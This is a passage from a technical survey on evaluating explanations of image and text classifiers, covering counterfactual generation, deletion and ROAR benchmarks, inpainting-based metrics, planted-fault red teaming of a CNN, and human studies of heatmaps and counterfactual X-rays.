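4. Compute the gradient of the substitute, $d = \nabla_z\big(p_f(z) + \lambda p_s(z)\big)$.
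5. Move the codes of other images along this direction, trying several distances, and keep the best result for each.

A direction from a single face flipped 96.0% of the age classifier's decisions and 97.5% of the smile classifier's on high-resolution CelebA images. On chest X-rays, the flip rate ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. The source image had little effect on the flip rate. Directions from five different faces flipped an average of 96.4% of the age classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

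A direction that changes the classifier's decision on every image may not correspond to a single attribute. The same age direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men, and directions derived from different source faces changed different features. The method therefore finds an effective way to change the decision, but the user has to work out which features changed.

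Sobieski and Biecek also turn the series of images into a heatmap. For each pixel, they replace the gradient with the change in the classifier's output divided by the pixel's own change. This is a poor replacement when many pixels change together, because it attributes the whole change in output to each of them. Suppose $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ and both pixels decrease steadily from 1 to 0. Each gets a credit of 1, although the output doesn't depend on $x_2$. In their tests, the maps were sparser than a plain image difference, but sparser maps can still contain this error.

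### Pulling entangled attributes apart

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) illustrates entanglement with a classifier for blond hair. An ordinary counterfactual can change the hair and eyebrows together, so a user can't tell which change affected the prediction. The paper's method, DiDAE, starts from the code $z$ that a large pretrained image model gives the picture, and splits the space of codes into separate directions $v_k$. The directions come from labels, if there are any, or from the main ways the codes vary, which may not match any concept a person would name.

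DiDAE approximates the classifier by a weighted sum of the code, $w^\top z$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. For each direction, it then computes the move that exactly reverses this score:

$$\delta_k = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

For example, let $w = (2, 0.1)$ and $z = (1, 1)$, so the score is 2.1. Changing the first coordinate by −2.1 reverses the score to −2.1. The classifier barely uses the second coordinate, so the same reversal requires a change of −42, and the decoder is unlikely to produce a realistic image from a code that far away. Almost any attribute can flip the approximate score if the change is large enough, so the size of the change matters more than whether the score flips.

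The method processes about 64 images per second, compared with 0.02 for most older methods. But in a test with a classifier that judges the brightness of a small square, only 17.5% of its edits flipped the decisions of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it, compared with 36.0% for SCE, a slower method. Every edit flips the approximate score by construction, so only the original classifier's output shows which edits worked.

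## Testing whether an explanation follows the classifier

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a classifier relied on, so researchers usually judge attribution maps by deletion and insertion scores, which measure how the classifier's output changes as the highlighted pixels are removed or added back. The output can change both because evidence is missing and because the altered image looks unlike a real one. Filling the removed regions with realistic content reduces the second effect, but the test then also depends on the generator.

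### Why deletion and insertion scores can mislead

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much image damage alone lowers a classifier's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

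The size of this effect depends on the classifier's training. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet-50 networks. Only one had learned to ignore patches of flat colour and still recognised heavily covered objects. Equally good maps would get different deletion scores on the two networks.

They also ranked the same attribution methods under 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four patch sizes and the two networks. Removing the highest-ranked patches first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the lowest-ranked first produced 23. With this much variation, a researcher who tries enough set-ups can make almost any method look good. In one comparison of three methods, for example, IG came first when the fill came from other photographs and last when it came from a diffusion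 model.

When random image patches were removed, the classifier stayed most confident in the original class if a diffusion model filled the gaps. Blücher and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier's output is reliable on such images. However, an inpainter that redraws the missing object would produce the same result.

They suggest subtracting one area from another:

$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{lowest first}} - A_{\text{highest first}}$$

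Each $A$ is the area under the curve of class probability as patches are removed in that order. If the areas are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. A random map scores about 0 regardless of the fill, because both orders lower the class probability equally. This score reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were mostly about weak methods. It is therefore a better default than deletion alone, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

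### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It computes a map for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images, so that the altered test images are not unfamiliar to them. The lower the networks' accuracy, the better the maps. Gradient saliency, IG and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on three large datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

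ROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the features that remain after removal, not which features the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses GAN-generated images as baselines for attribution, points out that ROAR mostly shows how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how deletion and ROAR differ. All 16 features contain the same random disturbance in different proportions, but only four also contain the signal that determines the label. Deleting the other 12 first quickly ruins the original linear model's accuracy, while retrained models lose no accuracy until signal features are deleted too. Hooker and colleagues conclude that deletion wrongly rewards a terrible ranking. But the original model does use those 12 features, because it needs them to subtract the disturbance, as in the earlier watermark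 example. Deletion therefore correctly shows that the model relies on them, while ROAR correctly shows that the label can be predicted without them.

Duplicated information causes a similar problem. If a classifier uses only the left one of two identical pixels, a correct map marks the left one for deletion, but the new network learns from the right one, so accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and the change of model.

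ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph without using a classifier. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Blurring finished attribution maps improved their ROAR results in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, so a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a map contains more of that information. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, which may explain part of their lead.

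The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map covers each bird exactly, removing the pixels it marks leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a new network trained on these images can learn to recognise. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid this by removing one randomly placed patch from half of the training images and fine-tuning a single network on them. They then delete each patch of a test image in turn and check whether the drops in the class score rank the patches in the same order as the map. Fine-tuning left a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs almost unchanged, at 76.9% compared with 76.1% before, so a user could deploy the fine-tuned network. However, deleting one patch at a time misses evidence that appears in two patches, because one copy always remains.

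### Inpainting towards the second choice

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, replace the top-ranked region with a plausible alternative. If the classifier's first choice is "husky" and its second is "wolf", a good map should highlight the area that has to change to make the animal a wolf. The test works as follows:

1. Ask Stable Diffusion for 20 images of each class, and keep the classes for which the classifier recognises at least half.
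2. Choose test images whose second-ranked class is on that list.
3. Compute the map for the top class, and reduce it to patches 16 pixels wide.
4. Mask the highest-ranked patches and inpaint them, using the name of the second class as the prompt. Repeat this with masks covering from 10% to 50% of the image.
5. Give the map 0 if the classifier doesn't switch to the second class, and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 if it does.
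6. Average over the images.

The weight is meant to confirm that the inpainted area caused the switch. It uses a second pair of maps, which explain the second class before and after inpainting. Write $M$ for the mask, and $T$ and $T'$ for the top-ranked areas of the "before" and "after" maps:

$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

If $T'$ contains 40 patches, of which 32 lie in the mask or in the old evidence for the second class, $w$ is 0.8.

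The method under test produces both of these maps, so the weight is partly circular. A method that always highlights the same central square would have $T' = T$ and get the full weight of 1. A method that draws a new random map each time, with a 30% mask, would get an expected weight of only 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Consistent maps therefore get a higher weight, whether or not they follow the classifier.

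Cohen and colleagues compared real attribution methods with random maps on a scale where the lowest-scoring map gets 0 and the highest gets 1. On a VGG network, the average gap between the real methods and random maps was 0.55 with the new test and 0.42 with the best older test, which blurs pixels. On a transformer, the new test did about as well as blurring. A wide gap is useful for ranking methods, but a test that gave high scores to any map centred on the object would also produce one.

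The human study covered cases where the new test and an older one scored different maps higher. The researchers sampled ten images for each older test. Twenty-two participants saw both maps with the image and the predicted class, and chose the map that fitted better. In 656 responses, they overwhelmingly chose the map that the new test scored higher. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the test measures both faithfulness and human plausibility. The study supports only the claim about plausibility, since the participants could not know what the classifier used. If it recognised huskies by the snow, for example, people would probably reject a map that correctly highlighted the snow.

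SmoothGrad ranked first on the convolutional networks in the older tests, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad did best in the new one. Scattered pixels may have distorted the older results by making images strange, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. But the new test may also favour compact maps, because Stable Diffusion repaints isolated pixels poorly. When a mask covers more than half the image, the model often just adds a second object.

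The test covers only maps for the top class, and only images for which Stable Diffusion can draw the classifier's second choice. For the ResNet and VGG networks, 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes qualified. The test is also slow, so it suits a final comparison of a few methods.

### Counterfactual tests for text

A different kind of test checks whether an attribution predicts how a model will respond to realistic changes. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) applied it to models that answer questions about a passage. One question was about two films, both documentaries. IG highlighted both occurrences of "documentary", which suggested that the model had compared them. But when the researchers replaced either or both with "romance", the model still answered "yes" every time.

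The researchers wrote such variants by hand for 50 yes-or-no questions. If a map's scores for the changed words added up to more than a threshold, they predicted that the answer would change. These predictions were correct for 72% of the questions with LIME, SHAP or IG, and for 84% with the researchers' own method, which scores pairs of words. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct for 52%.

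On 276 questions with misleading sentences added to the passage, that method reached 70% accuracy, LIME 68%, IG 62% and the model's own confidence 58%. The maps therefore contain some information about behaviour, but less than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same questions. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 6 points.

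Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, generate the variants automatically. They train a language model, the editor, to restore hidden words from the remaining text and its label. To test an attribution method, they hide the 10% of words it ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps with words that fit the classifier's second-choice label. If the prediction doesn't change, they hide 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer words they have to hide to change the prediction, the better the method.

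The predictor was the language model Gemma-2b, in one version fine-tuned for the task and another trained to follow general instructions. These are the average percentages of words hidden in film reviews, with one of the editors:

| Method | Fine-tuned | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Erasing one word at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Input times gradient | 40.5% | 42.9% |
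| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| IG | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Simple methods clearly beat random choice on the fine-tuned model but had only a small advantage on the instruction-following model, where no method consistently beat random choice on news topics. IG may have done poorly because the researchers used only five steps along the path, far fewer than its inventors recommend.

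Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called a text off-distribution if the predictor assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. When they used the gradient map to choose which words to replace, substituting an "unknown" token made 97.5% of texts off-distribution for the instruction-following model, compared with 1.4% to 8.3% for the editors' replacements. For the fine-tuned model, almost no texts were off-distribution with any type of replacement, but this may only be because fine-tuning had made the model worse at recognising odd text.

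The editor limits what the test can detect. If a classifier relies on a comma, a correct map will lead the test to hide it, but the editor may put it back because its edits don't account for the comma's effect on the classifier. The correct map then scores badly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may flip the label by exploiting a shortcut in the predictor.

### Checks for a pipeline with a generator

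These checks help to separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's:

| Check | Result that points to the generator |
|---|---|
| Randomise the classifier's weights, or train it differently | The edits and the map stay the same |
| Swap the generator | The classifier is the same, but different features come out on top |
| Vary the random seed | Maps differ as much between seeds as between classifiers |
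| Subtract the generated image from the original | The plain difference does as well as the attribution map |
| Use a baseline that needs no generator | The simpler map does as well and lacks the generator's extra detail |
| Plant a known cue | The edits change the cue even for a classifier that ignores it |

The first check should randomise the classifier's weights and then repeat the whole procedure, including generating a new counterfactual image. The original randomisation test recomputes only the map, which would leave the old counterfactual image in place. If the generator learned from the classifier, it also needs retraining with the randomised one. If a convincing lesion appears when the classifier's weights are random, it must come from the generator or its training data.

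Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, combined a planted cue with two differently trained classifiers. They put a black dot on most chest X-rays with pneumonia and on few healthy ones. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on the dot. A second training method, which considers each combination of dot and disease separately, produced one that largely ignored it. The researchers trained a cycle-consistent GAN with each classifier and used a separate dot detector $d$ to compare each image with its counterfactual:

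$$|d(x) - d(x')|$$

The average change was 0.80 for the classifier that relied on the dot and 0.12 for the one that didn't. With real medical devices in place of dots, it was 0.76 and 0.22. A GAN that had learned only how sick and healthy X-rays differ would have changed the dot for both classifiers, so this is good evidence that the edits followed the classifier. The usual scores were similar for the two classifiers. Similarity to the original was 98.0% and 98.4%, and the change in the classifier's output was 0.91 and 0.96.

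A method can also miss a planted cue. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) used a smile classifier with a known bias towards arched eyebrows. A search over raw pixels changed the smile classifier's prediction by adding small swirls to the face, but not that of a separate eyebrow classifier. The search used no generator, so avoiding generators doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

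The planted cue should be one that the method might handle poorly. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a dataset whose misleading cue covers more pixels than the real one, because some explainers may be biased towards small changes. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses synthetic birds whose parts a user can remove cleanly without an inpainter. Even with such data, the user must confirm that the classifier learned the intended cue.

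Swapping the generator is easier for text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the attribution methods ranked similarly with all three of their editors, while cruder replacements gave inconsistent rankings on the instruction-following model. One editor's quirks are therefore unlikely to have determined the result, but all three editors were trained on the same kind of examples, so they could share a bias.

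Varying the seed shows how much of the difference between two maps is due to chance. Suppose maps of the same image have a correlation of 0.7 when only the generator's seed changes. If maps for two classifiers that use different cues also have a correlation of 0.7, the maps don't distinguish the classifiers, but they do if that correlation is 0.2. The user should vary both the seed for generating images and the seed for training the generator, because the training seed can matter a lot, as it did for IG along a learned flow.

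The plain image difference matched the best paired map on handwritten digits in the DAC experiments. Kavak and Wachinger replaced the generated baselines with random noise and found little or no loss. Attribution maps can also be compared with maps that ignore the classifier, which are easy to produce. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* used random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map. Its negative result, that no attribution map beat the random one, came from a detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. On a second detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random one for edited photographs and 8 did for fully generated ones. Inpainting is a poor test for such detectors because it adds generated content, which is what they are meant to detect.

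For counterfactual images, the classifier itself can provide a comparison. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to turn an image of a 9 into a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, another looked adversarial, and a third, from a VAE, looked much more like a real 7. The classifier confidently labelled all three as 7, so its output couldn't show which image best reflected what it had learned.

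They therefore generate images from the classifier alone. Starting from noise, the program repeatedly follows the gradient of the target class score $f_t$ and adds a little fresh noise $r_j$:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla f_t(x_j) + \epsilon_j r_j$$

A counterfactual's average distance from these images measures how far it is from what the classifier has learned about the class. If the VAE's 7 is close to real 7s but far from the classifier's 7s, its realism probably comes from the VAE. Pixel distance is a crude measure, so this result can suggest that an explanation doesn't follow the classifier but can't prove it.

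### When a method and its test share an inpainter

If an attribution method removes a tractor's wheel and its inpainter draws the wheel back in, the explanation can miss the classifier's reliance on the wheel. A deletion test that uses the same inpainter also restores the wheel, so the classifier's score doesn't drop and the wrong explanation appears correct. Filling the region a different way could reveal the error.

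Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage of a shared fill. They computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each set of values with all four. The table shows how far each score (SRG) fell below the score with matching fills:

| Fill in the test | Average colour | Other photographs | Colour from the same image | Nearby pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
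| Other photographs | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colour from the same image | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Nearby pixels | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The columns are the fills used for the Shapley values. Matching fills scored best in three of the four rows and almost best in the other. The advantage was modest compared with some differences between methods. In the "nearby pixels" test, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the worst one, while the best method not based on Shapley values scored 0.35. These fills were all simple, so the advantage of sharing a diffusion model could be larger or smaller.

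Tuning an explanation method on the test used to evaluate it is also circular. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that a brute-force search for the pixel order with the best deletion score would be a kind of occlusion explanation. It would get the best score by construction, even on images where the classifier behaves erratically. DiffIG's guidance is a milder case of this circularity because it was trained to predict the gap between insertion and deletion scores.

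Adjusting the test has a similar effect. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) warns that researchers can manipulate faithfulness scores through seemingly innocent choices of settings. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. A researcher who tries 20 independent settings and reports the most favourable result will on average report an advantage of about 0.037 for the preferred method.

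Choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting results on another removes this kind of luck, but not a bias built into the test, such as ROAR's tendency to score blurry maps higher or an inpainter's tendency to redraw wheels. To remove that bias, the final comparison needs a fill and a measure that weren't used to design the method.

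## Whether people understand the classifier better

An explanation can accurately reflect how a classifier works without helping people understand it. Testing whether it helps requires experiments with people, and these measure at least three outcomes. Prediction is whether someone can say what the classifier will output for an image. Fault-finding is whether someone can tell that an output is wrong, or that the classifier relies on a cue it shouldn't. Confidence is how sure people feel.

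Predicting a classifier's outputs, knowing which of them are wrong, and feeling sure of them are three different outcomes. For example, a person who has noticed that a classifier outputs "pneumonia" whenever a lung looks cloudy can predict its outputs without knowing which are wrong. Convincing explanations may also make people feel sure of outputs they can't predict. StylEx's participants recognised attributes, which is different from all three outcomes.

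### What heatmaps add on their own

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested how well 320 lay participants could spot a classifier's mistakes. Each participant saw photographs with a ResNet-34's top label and confidence score, and decided whether each label was right. Most also saw one kind of explanation, either a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. As a control, one type of heatmap came from a separate network that highlights whatever stands out in a photograph and has no information about the classifier. The study left out IG, SHAP and plain gradients because their heatmaps were too noisy in a pilot.

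The classifier had labelled only a third of the images correctly. It had misclassified another third, and the rest were adversarial examples. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
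| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

(Extremal Perturbation searches for a fixed share of the pixels that gives the class the highest score.)

Grad-CAM helped no more than the heatmap that ignores the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar training images than with no explanation. When the dog photographs were adversarial, any explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label.

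Results for ordinary photographs look better, though not all of the gain comes from heatmaps. After Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet results to match how often easy and hard images occur, people who saw only the label and confidence score beat the classifier alone by 4 percentage points, and people with heatmaps beat it by 6 to 8. Performance also depends on what people know about the subject, since anyone who recognises a lorikeet can reject the label "bee eater" without an explanation.

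The usual automatic scores predicted these results poorly. The overlap between a heatmap and a box drawn around the object had a correlation of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment in which 1,150 participants studied five examples and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. People who received an uninformative heatmap of visually striking areas predicted worse than people who received no explanation. A study therefore needs both control groups, because a heatmap can lead to better predictions than an uninformative one without leading to better predictions than no explanation.

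### Predicting a pneumonia classifier

The translation method GANterfactual did badly on brain scans in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, but much better in a study with people. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a cycle-consistent GAN with an extra loss that penalizes translations that don't change the classifier's answer. It changed the answer for 94.7% of chest X-rays, compared with 37.8% for the same GAN without that loss.

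The study had 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Each saw counterfactual images, LIME maps or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. A slider blended the X-ray into the explanation. For each of 12 X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's and then learned its answer. The classifier was wrong on six of the 12, so a participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the classifier was always right would have predicted only half of its answers.

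People given counterfactuals predicted the classifier's decisions far more accurately, averaging 1.47 standard deviations above people given LRP and 1.55 above people given LIME. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations means that a random person from the counterfactual group beats a random person from the other group about 86% of the time. People in the counterfactual group were also better at describing the cue, cloudiness in the lungs. But they did not trust the classifier significantly more than the LIME group did, so trust was a poor sign of understanding.

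People probably learned less than the prediction result suggests. A counterfactual always moves away from the classifier's answer, so if the slider clears the lungs, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia. Participants could learn this rule from the feedback and apply it without knowing how cloudy a lung has to be. Heatmaps don't reveal the answer this way. Removing the explanations before the final predictions would make the test fairer. The better descriptions are stronger evidence of understanding, though the counterfactuals displayed the cue almost directly.

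Mertes and colleagues also had no group without an explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) included such a group in a study that presented explanations as sentences, tables or charts. It compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals that give a single altered value, and counterfactuals that give a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with ranges improved understanding significantly over no explanation. This result applies loosely at best to images, but it is a reason to doubt that a single counterfactual image helps by default.

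The evidence from other prediction tasks is mixed. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) studied a model that answers questions about photographs. An inpainter removed part of a photograph, and participants saw how the model's answer changed. They then predicted whether its answer would change for a new edited image. Counterfactual examples improved these predictions more than random examples did. But when the model's own attention map chose the region to remove, the generated examples did worse than random ones. The paper counts test episodes instead of people in its sample sizes, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

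*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) summarises a small study of the feature-swapping method by Goyal and colleagues. The 26 participants were 77.8% accurate when shown the swapped regions, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation. The differences reached 87% and 51% confidence, well below the usual 95%.

### Images sorted by the classifier's score

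Without training a generator, a user could sort images by the classifier's score and look for a pattern. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with using a generator, on drawings of imaginary animals made of blocks. The two species differ in the position of their legs, but colour and block shape are also correlated with species in the training data. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

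The counterfactuals had an unusual advantage, because the classifier was also the generator. It was an invertible network $\varphi$ that turns an image into features and can turn the features back into an image. A linear layer with weights $w$ computes the score, so a counterfactual is

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

and its score differs from the original's by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top w$. No second black box can add its own habits. The sorted version was a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" of one species to "very certain" of the other.

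Of 240 participants, the researchers kept 192 who had evidently understood the task. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Attribute | Relevant | Counterfactuals | Sorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Background colour | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

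The overall difference was not significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour, which influenced the classifier most, but misled some of them about the background. The background colour shifted slightly in the counterfactuals, by 0.045 compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one people mentioned this shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

Participants who judged the background relevant weren't entirely wrong, since changing it flipped 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, but participants could hardly have seen that in the images.

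A third group saw concept explanations, which highlight regions that activate the same internal pattern in several images. The group averaged 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many participants expected the highlights to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently, and the highlights couldn't separate an animal's colour from its shape.

*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) offers a possible remedy for the background problem by generating "alterfactual" images, which change as much as possible without changing the classifier's answer. For a classifier that checks whether people are wearing face masks correctly, only the mask stayed the same. A person who sees the background change while the answer doesn't has good reason to ignore the background.

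### Planted faults

The biologists who used QuAC on misclassified synapses were investigating a real error, with no known answer to check against. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier so that they could check people's answers. Pasted patches, such as a smiley, triggered four of the faults. Ordinary objects triggered another four. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the classifier label the photograph "cicada". Redrawing the whole image in a style such as jaguar fur triggered the other four.

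The researchers tested 16 of the attribution methods on an easier task, without human participants. They ran each method on images that already contained a planted patch and measured how well its map matched the patch's location. Most scored barely higher than an edge detector, if at all. This is evidence against the maps, but it doesn't show how often a person using them would find the fault.

The human test covered feature synthesis, which generates images that push the classifier towards a chosen class, without needing a photograph that contains the trigger. One method fine-tunes a GAN to draw patches that make the classifier output "cicada", in the hope that they will look like the trigger, a fork. For each fault, participants saw ten generated images and picked the trigger from eight options. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 saw images from each of the nine methods, and the remaining 100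 saw images from all nine together.

The best single method was right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method succeeded on the style faults. Casper and colleagues add that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer.

A year later, an improved version of the GAN method set a new record in a competition on the same benchmark (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Teams also had to guess four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The GAN team identified all four, as did an entrant whose method ranks words by the classifier's sensitivity to them and generates no images. A team that refined its pictures with a diffusion model produced the most realistic pictures but identified only three triggers. The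 guesses came from specialists, so they don't show that other people would do as well.

The style faults remained hard to identify. This is disappointing because generated images should have their greatest advantage over heatmaps in showing changes to a whole scene. But the most successful methods draw patches, which are poorly suited to showing a style, and the benchmark didn't include counterfactuals that alter the entire image.

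### Confidence in wrong predictions

In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) measured the confidence of two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. The paper's version of latent search uses an autoencoder to turn a chest X-ray into a short animation in which the signs of disease disappear.

The radiologists viewed 240 X-rays twice, once with three gradient-based maps and once with the animation and a heatmap of its changes. The classifier had predicted a disease in every image, and half of these predictions were wrong. The radiologists rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5, so a perfect explanation would lead them to give correct predictions a 5 and wrong ones a 1.

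With the animation, the radiologists' confidence rose by 0.15 for correct predictions, which was significant, and by 0.04 for wrong ones, which was not. The gap between them widened by 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the ratings are treated as independent, so the widening could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that the radiologists became better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

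*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the same data by disease. The animations worked best for masses, where confidence rose by an average of 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by an average of 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port (an implanted device for delivering drugs) for a mass. The animation then shrank the port, which exposed the mistake. These results are encouraging, but each average comes from only 40 ratings.

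Most mistakes are less obvious than a shrinking port. Suppose a classifier wrongly sees pneumonia in a slightly blurred X-ray. A good generator can turn the X-ray into a sharp image of a healthy-looking lung, just as it would for a patient who really had pneumonia. A doctor who sees the apparent disease disappear may conclude that it was there. The pair of images correctly explains the classifier's answer but gives almost no information about whether that answer is right.

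A convincing counterfactual can be weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Suppose half the predictions are correct, and the counterfactual looks convincing for 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. A convincing image should raise the doctor's belief that the prediction is correct from 50% to only 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%. A better generator may make the images more convincing in both cases, which would raise the doctor's confidence without making mistakes easier to spot.

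Heatmaps can mislead in the same way. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found that attention maps often misled people by highlighting the relevant part of a photograph when the model's answer was wrong.

An animation can also leave out some of the evidence. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, merely encoding and decoding an X-ray that showed a disease lowered the predicted probability of that disease by 0.12 on average. The autoencoder had lost features that the classifier used, so the radiologists could not see those features change.

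Two readers are too few to settle the question, and several recent papers have left it open. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* notes that researchers have studied how to evaluate counterfactual images much less than how to evaluate attribution maps. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) recruited 24 people to try interactive explanations, including counterfactuals, but used mock-ups, so it couldn't show how people respond to a real generator's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues leave for future work whether clinicians find their images useful for auditing.

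*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* suggests using retinal images from a diffusion model to train medical professionals. Trainees could learn the classifier's mistakes along with the real signs of disease. A study of such images should include many wrong predictions and measure separately how often people accept right and wrong predictions.
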